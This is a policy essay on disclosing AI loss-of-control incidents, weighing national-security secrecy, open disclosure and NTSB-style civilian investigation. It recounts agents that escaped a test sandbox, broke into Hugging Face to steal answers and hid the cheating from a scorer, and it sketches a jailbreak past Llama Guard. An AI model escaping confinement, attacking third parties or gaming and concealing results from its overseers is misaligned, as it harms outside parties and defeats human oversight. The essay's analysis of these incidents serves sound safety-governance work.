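It is hard to decide what counts as an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, an official could declare an emergency over any embarrassing escape. The speed of incidents can also weaken the case for national security handling as well as strengthen it. Gruetzemacher concedes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, in which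 case only safeguards built beforehand would help, and engineers can build better safeguards if they know how earlier ones failed.

Defenders reply that officials should settle thresholds and powers now because they cannot do so during a crisis. Some of that work has started. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, such as scheming and deception, so that organizations can agree on their responses in advance. The argument for planning ahead seems right, and it strongly supports giving serious incidents priority. But it has little bearing on secrecy once the danger is over. An agency can contain an escape in a week and publish the cause three months later. Somani and colleagues, who take the emergency seriously, want governments to improve information sharing among everyone involved and to protect employees who report problems.

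### Companies may tell an agency what they would never publish

A frank incident report may reveal a company's trade secrets, expose it to lawsuits and frighten its customers. The company might still give the report to an agency it trusted to keep it confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses in encryption well before they told the public, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential" to national security.

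But finding a flaw in someone else's encryption makes a company look good, so the encryption reports reveal little about how candid companies would be about their own failures, such as losing control of a model. Companies also have reasons to distrust the government. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, and the NSA is part of the same department. In October a presidential task force told companies to report incidents and rogue behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That warning may lead engineers to say less in their reports.

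A defender could point out that relations between Anthropic and the NSA survived the dispute. The agency made separate arrangements with the company and kept experimenting with Mythos, although export controls temporarily interrupted some of its access. Companies can evidently sue one part of the government while working with another. A legal duty to report would also make goodwill less important, though it would not make the reports more candid. This argument depends mainly on the promise of confidentiality, which a civilian body could also make.

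### Security status brings money, clearances and attention

Companies pay for safety work out of their own budgets and can cut it when a competitor gets ahead. Arnold thinks national security handling could change this. He describes government spending on AI security as "strategic co-investment" that would strengthen the leading companies financially. He expects defence-minded members of Congress to support this spending even though they dislike regulation. Security clearances would let more of a company's staff see intelligence about who is trying to break into its systems.

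Security status has brought attention. In October 2026 President Trump put Clayton in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force's demand for incident reports went beyond the June order.

The objection is that the money may pay for guards and locked data centres, which protect a model from thieves but do not explain why it disobeyed. Attention from security officials can also make civilian work less open. Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials on June 26 about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The letter came less than four weeks after the order gave the NSA its leading role.

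Supporters can answer that security includes preventing misbehaviour by AI systems. The NSA defines AI security as protecting these systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", and a sandbox escape is a clear case of doing the wrong thing. Under that definition, the agency could fund research into why models break their limits. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does, because much of its budget is secret.

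### Ortega's incident regime

These arguments leave open what an agency would actually do on the day a company called. Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has worked out an answer. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, starts from sectors he calls "security-critical", where the worst events could kill thousands of people within months. He names nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, and argues that frontier AI belongs with them because its capabilities are growing so fast. He then borrows from the rules that American regulators already apply to those sectors. His regime would be compulsory and would have five steps:

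1. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, the developer writes a *national security case*, a structured argument that the model does not pose a national security risk. A broad claim, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", rests on narrower claims, and each narrower claim rests on evidence. For example, the developer might show that novices find no more software flaws with the model's help than without it.
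2. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident, even if nobody comes to harm.
3. The developer notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. It describes what happened, the effects and what it has done so far. If necessary, the agency coordinates an emergency response.
4. Once the danger has passed, the agency may investigate the cause. It can demand documents, test the model from outside and get some access to its internal workings.
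5. The agency may order changes to safety and security procedures, at the company that had the incident and at every other developer to which the lesson applies.

The definition of an incident is the most original part. The OECD defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead ..." harms such as death or disrupted infrastructure. Ortega objects that the engineers on duty may not know what could plausibly happen to a water plant. They can more easily compare an event with a claim their company has already written down.

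He illustrates the regime with a hypothetical attack. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to write spear-phishing emails (deceptive messages tailored to particular people) to employees of the electricity grid. In its national security case, the developer had acknowledged that the model could help with a cyberattack, but claimed that its guardrails would withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. The attack weakens that claim, so the developer has an incident to report.

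Six hours after the discovery, the developer calls the agency's emergency line and passes on what it knows about the attacker's identity and plans. The developer has already blocked the attacker's known internet addresses. The agency warns the grid companies, checks that the attack has not yet succeeded, helps protect the employees and gives the attacker's details to the police.

Twenty days after the report, the agency begins its investigation. It obtains the full log of the attacker's exchanges with the model, including the model's written reasoning, and finds a new jailbreak that got past Llama Guard, a smaller model that screens requests and answers. Investigators then vary the attacker's prompts to learn which parts made the jailbreak work.

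The agency's orders apply to other developers as well as the original company. Every developer that has not been testing for spear-phishing must add those tests to its national security case. The agency also finds other prompts that would have fooled Llama Guard and turns them into a test that developers must run before releasing a model. The regime covers all of safety learning, from recording the failure to changing practice, which is more than Executive Order 14409 attempts.

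Ortega describes a human attacker, but the definition would also suit containment failures well. If a developer had claimed that its model could not leave a sandbox, any escape would be an incident, even if the model did nothing afterward. But the duties begin at public release, so they would not have required a report on the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, which was an internal model under test. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for models they use internally. The America First Policy Institute wants to close a similar gap in the June order by requiring developers to disclose state-of-the-art systems to the government at any stage of development.

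Ortega admits other gaps. A developer could reduce its reporting duties by making fewer claims, so he suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims. He sets no standard for how much evidence "weakens" a claim. He also leaves aside whether a government agency would have the technical capacity to investigate, although the regime could not work without it.

Little of this requires secrecy from researchers. The police need to keep the suspect's identity quiet for a while, and the agency should not publish the jailbreak before other developers have had time to block it, but coordinated disclosure would be enough for both. The cause of the failure and the revised safety claims could be public. The agency could not order the whole industry to fix a weakness without telling the industry something about it. Ortega does not insist on an intelligence agency, and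 the regulators he takes as models are civilian. But his regime includes no duty to publish, so an agency could follow every step without releasing anything to outside researchers.

### The facts on which the case depends

The case for security handling depends on factual claims that could turn out to be false:

- An explanation detailed enough to help other developers would also teach attackers or rivals something they could not soon discover themselves.
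- Security agencies can explain a model's misbehaviour at least as well as developers, civilian testers and outside evaluators can, and can keep the evidence safe.
- Some losses of control would move too fast for ordinary arrangements but slowly enough for officials to make a difference.
- Companies would report more failures, and report them more frankly, to a security agency than to a civilian body that also promised confidentiality.
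- The extra money and attention would reach research on why models break their limits, as well as protection against theft.

If the claim about attackers and rivals is false, the other claims could still justify a large role for the NSA in urgent incidents, and even confidential reporting by companies. They would not justify withholding the causes of a failure from researchers after the danger has passed.

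## The case for open disclosure

If an investigation into an AI failure reaches the wrong conclusion, developers who act on it will repair the wrong thing. Supporters of open disclosure want companies and agencies to publish their findings after a containment failure and let outside researchers see enough of the evidence to check those findings. Most of what these supporters wrote in 2026 concerned the government's secret review of new models, so some of their arguments need adapting to apply to incident records.

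### Errors that nobody outside can catch

Mingyan (Iris) Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to the NSA director's double role under Executive Order 14409. The director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. If a badly written test gave a dangerous model a low score, the agency would see nothing wrong. The Treasury and CISA help design the benchmark, but they would also be checking their own work.

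An agency that investigated a sandbox escape, wrote the official explanation and then approved the repair would have the same problem, but worse. A benchmark at least produces a score, whereas someone has to interpret a transcript to explain an escape, and two competent people can disagree about whether the model misunderstood an instruction or ignored it.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complains that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance" of the hidden benchmarks. Relevance matters more for safety research, because the benchmarks measure how well a model can hack, not whether it obeys.

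Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Academics who study AI risk cannot learn how the government set its threshold or whether it applies the threshold consistently. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or checks car safety, it publishes criteria or keeps records that courts and independent experts can later examine. Hickok concedes that the secrecy has a purpose, since an adversary who read the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can detect.

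Liu's remedy would leave the benchmark secret. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would judge. The agencies would keep the final decision. Outside assessment would probably catch some errors. But the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking.

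There is some direct evidence that outsiders notice failures. When OpenAI disclosed in August that its models had reached the public internet during cyber tests, it credited two external testing partners with identifying the incidents. But outside evaluators were running those tests, so involving more outsiders also creates more sandboxes that can fail.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

The British defence think tank RUSI is concerned more with who can examine a model than with errors. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (June 2026) describes three consequences of deciding access on security grounds.

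One argument for open disclosure is that researchers' access is fragmented. Each company sets its own terms for outside researchers, and governments make separate demands. Some security researchers do not know what kind of access they have received or how far they may probe a model. If two teams investigated the same failure under different terms, they might disagree only because one had seen less.

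RUSI contrasts the American order with European law. The AI Act publicly sets out the EU AI Office's powers to demand documents from developers, evaluate general-purpose models and bring in independent experts. The European arrangement has problems too, because companies are reluctant to open their models to a regulator, and the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining it. But because the rules are public, researchers who think the access is inadequate can argue about what the rules require.

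RUSI uses "exclusion" mainly to mean the exclusion of other countries. Stan (2026) reported an example three months later in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies". Since the British institute publishes much of its work, delaying its tests could deprive the whole field of information that a purely American review might never release.

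RUSI uses "capture" to mean that governments can make companies do what they want. Without a shared standard for access and disclosure, each company negotiates alone. A company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse a request, and one that hopes to become a trusted partner has commercial reasons to agree. Either might agree to keep an incident quiet.

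RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention and that there are reasonable arguments for giving vetted experts more access than the public. It objects to terms of access that outsiders cannot see. A government could address much of this objection by publishing the terms while keeping the restrictions.

### How classification creates its own experts

Leicht describes a process that would make early secrecy hard to reverse. Once an agency classifies the important information, it can argue that only its own people understand the problem well enough to handle it. Outsiders who disagree cannot show that they are right, because they lack security clearances and access to a SCIF, a secure room for reading classified documents.

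With incident records, the effect would grow over time. The cleared investigators of one escape would learn things that nobody else knew, which would make them the best qualified to investigate the next one. They would then receive the records of that escape too, while academics studied older failures of older models.

Leicht gives some evidence that this is not inevitable. The civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) seemed close to being shut down in 2026, yet the administration brought it back into the work, which he attributes to its competence. He therefore wants outside evaluators to grow quickly, while they still have more expertise than anyone except the developers. If they are better than the NSA at testing models, their competence is a reason to involve them. That seems right, but they can stay better only if somebody keeps showing them new failures.

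### Researchers without clearances

The United States ordinarily grants security clearances only to its citizens, and a government agency or cleared contractor must sponsor the application. Many people who work on AI safety are foreign nationals, students, or staff of small nonprofits without government contracts, and would fail one of these conditions.

The June ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5 showed how far such a rule can reach. RUSI reports that it also covered Mythos 5 and applied to "foreign national Anthropic employees". Taken literally, it barred foreign engineers who had helped build the models' safeguards from using the models to check whether those safeguards worked. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to avoid the difficulties of complying.

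The ban raised concerns in Congress. In August, a Senate letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) asked whether the administration would use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States and whether independent experts would have any chance to take part.

The teams that investigate failures are small. Three people went into OpenAI to study the attack on Hugging Face, two from the nonprofit evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, and they spent a total of six days there. Apollo Research planned to send six people for a longer assessment of OpenAI's models. If one member of a three-person team cannot get a clearance, the team loses a third of its staff. A small nonprofit would also have to find a secure room, which the large research centres on Liu's list already have. Liu's proposal would solve part of the problem of errors but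 exclude most of these people.

Defenders of security handling can reply that much safety research uses published models and needs no incident logs. They can also propose giving more people security clearances. The cases above show how a rule can exclude researchers but not how many, so it is hard to say how much research would stop.

### Rules that only the largest companies have read

More than two dozen groups from the left and the right wrote to President Trump on September 9 to ask for the release of the White House framework. The groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could entrench them. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the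 conversations. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same case on competitive grounds.

This is a weaker argument about safety research than the others. According to the leaked accounts, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities, which small companies rarely build. Secret rules about incidents would do more damage. If officials told five large developers about a fault in a common type of sandbox and asked them to keep it confidential, every smaller company and university with that type of sandbox would keep using it.

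In a separate statement, Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a more useful comparison, with banks. A bank's external auditors cannot recognize a violation unless they know how the regulator defines one. Similarly, an evaluator who does not know what the government counts as a serious incident cannot tell whether a developer has failed to report one.

### What companies already withhold

All of these arguments are about whether openness is better than state secrecy. But if the government stays out, the developer keeps the logs of an escape and may publish nothing. This is the hardest objection to the case for open disclosure, because a classified report that reaches a few engineers at other companies is better than a file nobody outside the company sees.

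*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay from the summer of 2025, collects evidence of what companies withhold. Its author, then a participant in the MATS training programme for safety researchers, was confident that the leading developers kept some safety research internal but much less sure why. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the safety work there went unpublished. Google DeepMind had reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers at Anthropic said they were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

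The testimony conflicts in places. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company published most of its work relevant to existential risk, while Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback against research that drew attention to such risks. The essay treats these accounts as anecdotes and suggests that ordinary causes, such as a lack of time, probably explain most of the unpublished work.

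Some of the other motives it proposes fit incident reports well. A company may not want to describe a problem before it has a solution. It may also hide a repair that works but costs too much to use, since publishing it would lead people to ask why the company had not adopted it. The essay calls commercially motivated withholding "safety hoarding" and compares it to the self-driving car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues found through interviews in 2025 that companies treated crash data as a competitive advantage.

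Companies can also control what outsiders publish. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, released OpenAI's answers to a survey. OpenAI stated that outside testers needed prior approval to publish results from pre-release testing. It also had the final say on what went into its system cards, the documents that describe how a company tested a model. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he said the company had placed increasingly restrictive limits on his published research (Fortune, 2024).

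The Hugging Face attack tested these habits. Eight days after Hugging Face disclosed it, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had given its exact date, and Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a public technical report and later gave METR's team access. In August it answered questions from Representative Greg Casar. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office (2026) called the answers insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs, though they revealed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices". Casar obtained this information through an ordinary letter, without any secrecy rule.

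OpenAI's chief executive promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". By December, the evaluator Apollo was saying that OpenAI had limited its assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce, another evaluator, said its pilot had also fallen short of that standard. Anthropic has gone further, at least on paper. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that the company was giving METR's researchers the access its own employees have. The difference between the two companies suggests that company secrecy can change, which is also a reason not to rely on goodwill, because a company can withdraw access it has volunteered.

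Many failures may be visible only to the developer. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reported that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who study AI policy, warned in October that companies had often not deployed safeguards on the models they ran internally. Employees who tell the public about such problems take a risk. That same month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety. They also said the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI defended its decision.

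### When a government would reveal more

Governments sometimes publish what a company would not, most obviously when the company is foreign. CAISI, for example, published research on serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a letter released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Budd praised this work and argued that open findings help later researchers. In an August letter, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) cited CAISI and the British institute's preliminary evaluation of the guardrails on Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

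The American government has less reason to publicize the failures of American companies that it regards as strategic assets. Budd was protesting reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* story that said the pause would last while the administration carried out the June order. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce key documents in Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the framework, despite an agreement in September.

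Government handling of incidents could also reveal more if officials had the power to demand records and then shared what they learned. Casar could only ask for OpenAI's logs, whereas the agency Ortega proposes could have required them and ordered every developer to check for the same fault. Even if the agency kept the full report secret, more engineers would learn from the failure than if OpenAI had told nobody. Executive Order 14409 creates no such power, so a security agency acting under it would mostly learn what a company chose to tell it, and might then stop the company from telling anyone else.

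Supporters of openness can fairly reply that company secrets are easier to reveal than classified ones. Brundage could leave OpenAI and describe the limits on his research, and the three dismissed researchers could take their complaint to the press. They may have risked their jobs or a lawsuit, but someone who revealed classified findings in the same way would risk prison. Company secrets also come out through leaks, in court or when they lose their commercial value. Classification blocks several of these routes to disclosure without removing the company's own reasons for silence.

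These critics also do not want to leave disclosure to the companies. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published after the Hugging Face attack, AI policy and safety leaders asked the administration for a thorough investigation supported by independent auditors. Leicht wants legal protection for whistleblowers and a law that gives outside evaluators a formal role. The essay on closed-door research suggests a legal duty to publish safety research under certain conditions, but notes that companies might respond by relabelling the work or doing less of it.

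This reply answers the objection in principle, but it depends on laws that Congress has not yet passed, whereas a system of government review already exists. If companies would realistically disclose nothing without government involvement, the case for openness supports mandatory disclosure much more than it supports keeping the government out.

### What advocates of openness would hold back

Hardly anyone in this camp wants to publish everything. The coalition letter accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, and Budd asked for publication only "to the extent possible". The closed-door essay supports withholding working jailbreaks for models already in public use, and safety research that could also make other companies' models more capable. It would allow a short delay for preliminary findings that people might misread. It also warns that future models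 may train on published accounts of AI misbehaviour and learn to behave that way, but expresses uncertainty about whether this risk outweighs the benefits of publishing.

For a sandbox escape, these exceptions would cover the commands the model used, any unfixed software flaw and perhaps part of the transcript. They would leave much to publish, including which limits the model crossed, how long the escape went unnoticed, which safeguard failed and what the developer changed. Deciding what to withhold is hard when the failed safeguard is itself the unfixed flaw. In that case, most of the critics' reasoning supports coordinated disclosure, with publication once a fix is ready.

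Someone still has to decide what to remove from a report. In Apollo's pilot, OpenAI may remove confidential information, but Apollo may publicly describe any constraints it meets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) offers a stronger safeguard. It opens by stating that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions, other than those noted in the text. Readers cannot see the missing passages, but an outside investigator has told them whether those passages mattered. A security agency could let investigators publish the same kind of statement without declassifying any details.

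## The case for protected reports and independent civilian investigation

Supporters of a third position want the law to protect people who report failures, because a company is unlikely to admit them to an agency that can punish it. They also want a civilian body with no stake in the outcome to investigate serious failures and publish its findings, because outsiders are unlikely to believe a company that has investigated itself.

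Their model is aviation. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on the way into Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). An AI developer that quietly repairs its sandbox after an escape likewise leaves its competitors without a warning.

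### How NASA handles a pilot's report

After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to fund a reporting system. It recognized that pilots would not trust a programme run by the agency that enforces the rules against them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

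Anyone in aviation can file a report about a mistake or a hazard. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert an organization that can fix it, without identifying the reporter.
2. For the reports they select for closer study, an analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
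3. NASA removes the strip that carries the reporter's name and address and sends it back as proof of filing.
4. Staff put the anonymous account into a public database and destroy the original.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The regulation in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the agency from using a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years, and she must have filed her report within 10 days.

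The exclusion of accidents would matter a great deal for AI. OpenAI's agents harmed another company when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a rule copied from aviation would probably treat that attack as an accident and not protect people who reported it, though it would protect people who reported the near misses beforehand. OpenAI's published timeline mentions an observation in late May, about six weeks before the attack, and The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* asks what the company did with it.

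NASA can pass on a warning about a hazard, but it cannot order anyone to fix it. In 2023, for example, it warned Los Angeles airport about confusing taxiway markings, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

### Investigators who do not regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It is independent of the FAA and writes no regulations. It can subpoena evidence, and airlines must preserve wreckage and records for it. It publishes its view of the probable cause and recommends changes. The FAA must respond to the recommendations but may reject them.

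Federal law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Courts admit the investigators' factual reports, so a passenger's family can use the recovered flight data against an airline but has to prove the cause with its own experts. The law also forbids the board to release cockpit voice recordings, but the board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. Congress could write a similar rule for the transcript of an AI escape, so that investigators publish the passages that explain the failure and withhold working attack code.

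The board invites engineers from the airline and the manufacturer to help because they know the aircraft, but it excludes the companies' lawyers and writes the conclusions itself. An AI investigation would need the developer's engineers for the same reason.

Ortega's incident regime lets one agency both investigate incidents and order changes. Aviation separates those powers partly because the regulator may have contributed to the accident. The FAA employs the air traffic controllers, so if it alone had investigated the Flight 514 crash, it would have been judging a clearance its own staff gave. An AI agency that had approved a developer's safety case would face the same conflict of interest if the developer's model escaped.

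Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a body like the NTSB for AI incidents. (Jason Ross Arnold, who favours military-grade security, is a different person.) They published the proposal in *The Guardian* in September, and Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarizes it. The body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To reassure developers, each investigation would begin only after a clearly defined trigger and cover only the incident itself, and the law would protect some confidential information.

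### The Air Force's two inquiries

The US military uses separate investigations to encourage candour while still publishing findings. After a serious crash, the Air Force usually convenes a safety board, which can promise witnesses confidentiality. The Air Force uses their statements to prevent further crashes and may not use them to discipline anyone. A second board then writes a report for the public and the families. It receives the physical evidence and other facts from the safety board, but not the confidential statements, so it has to interview the witnesses again. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold such statements from companies that wanted them for a lawsuit.

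The Air Force precedent is useful because it comes from inside the national security system. The Air Force keeps confidential statements separate from its account of what happened, and it releases the account. An intelligence agency investigating a sandbox escape could do the same. But both boards belong to the organization that had the accident, so neither is independent in the way the NTSB is.

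### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 in an attempt to copy the NTSB for computer security. Its members came from federal agencies and private companies. The board's best-known report, from 2024, examined how hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and described the company's failures. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, credits the report with finding root causes and changing behaviour. The government published this detailed account even though foreign espionage against American officials is clearly a national security matter.

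However, the board could not subpoena anyone, and it existed only under an executive order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it with a memo while the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. The NTSB, which Congress established by law, has lasted about sixty years.

### Whether protection increases reporting and safety

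NASA received about 400 reports a month when its system opened and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

These figures show that people use the system, but they don't measure how much of the reporting is due to protection. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the volume depends on how much people fly. The waiver may also inflate the count, because it gives a pilot who drifts off her altitude a reason to file even if nobody will learn anything from the report.

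Denmark offers a better comparison. In 2001 its parliament passed a law that made reports of air traffic incidents confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Air traffic cannot have grown enough to explain the increase. But the same law also made reporting compulsory, so the protections cannot explain all of the increase either.

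Protection seems to improve the content of reports too. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) finds that crews describe events more fully, including their own errors, when a report cannot lead to enforcement. The foundation also warns that its data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much the risk has changed.

That warning applies to the whole claim that reporting makes flying safer. *Congress moves at tech pace* attributes much of aviation's safety record, about one fatal accident per 100 million flights, to the industry's practice of sharing information without assigning blame. But aircraft, engines and pilot training improved over the same decades. NASA can point to specific changes its reports helped bring about, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts conversation during critical parts of a flight, but it concedes that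 nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

Hospitals have copied aviation with less success. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' incident reports covered about 14% of the harmful events that reviewers had identified in Medicare patients' records. Classen and colleagues (2011, *Health Affairs*) reviewed 795 patient records from three American hospitals. A systematic search found 354 adverse events, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had captured four. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found that English hospitals with more reports tended to score better on a staff survey of safety culture but did not have lower death rates.

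So a low count can mean either that a hospital is safe or that its staff don't report incidents, and the same would be true of AI companies. AI companies would be easier to check, because their systems can log every action an agent takes. An auditor could search a sample of those logs for escapes and compare the results with the company's reports.

### Why the July incident may not have been reportable

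By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the attack on Hugging Face may not have counted as one.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

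California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. The definition has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
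3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Nobody died or was injured in July, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The fourth does not require an injury, but an incident must satisfy all three of its elements.

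The first element is deception. The models bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they had done.

The second element requires the deception to have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The attack happened during an evaluation that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this element.

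They consider the third element the hardest to satisfy. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a theft of test answers falls far short of 50 deaths. A prosecutor could reply that California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is what happened here. But that reply would not settle the matter, because the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of mass harm.

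Later evidence made the first element easier to prove. In their September article, Arnold and Llerena cited METR's finding that the agents had tried to learn about the automated scorer so they could hide their cheating from it. That finding came from an inquiry that OpenAI had consented to. The state laws therefore put reporting and investigation in the wrong order. A developer may not know whether it has to report an incident until someone has investigated, and one that would rather not report has little reason to investigate thoroughly.

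Even a mandatory report would have revealed little, since the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena would broaden the duty to cover events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose a safety or security failure. A company could send a short notice first and a full account after dealing with the emergency.

*Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies the same weakness in American law, which has no good way to handle serious testing incidents that pose no imminent catastrophe. European law may be stricter. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, and The Next Web states that this requirement covers the July attack.

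### Who may read the reports

Reports under these laws are confidential but not classified. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Officials may forward them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, and the state publishes anonymized totals each year.

The rules are stricter for the risk assessments that companies submit for models they use internally. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict officials from sharing these assessments, even though they are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. A warning about deceptive behaviour could end up "locked away in a state agency in Illinois" that has neither the staff nor the authority to act on it.

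Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Article 78(5) lets the European Commission and member states share such information with regulators in countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement with them. If the United States signed one, American officials could learn about an American company's failure from the Commission.

Civilian confidentiality can thus stop safety learning at the same step as classification. Aviation avoids this because NASA withholds the reporter's identity but publishes the account, whereas the AI laws mostly keep the account itself confidential.

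### The FRONTIER Act and outside evaluators

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, a bipartisan group introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which went to committee the same day (LegiScan, 2026). The bill would remove the injury requirement for stolen weights and for loss of control, and give developers 72 hours to report once they have reason to believe an incident has occurred. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets "loss of control" to include any escape from a sandbox, but the bill does not define the term.

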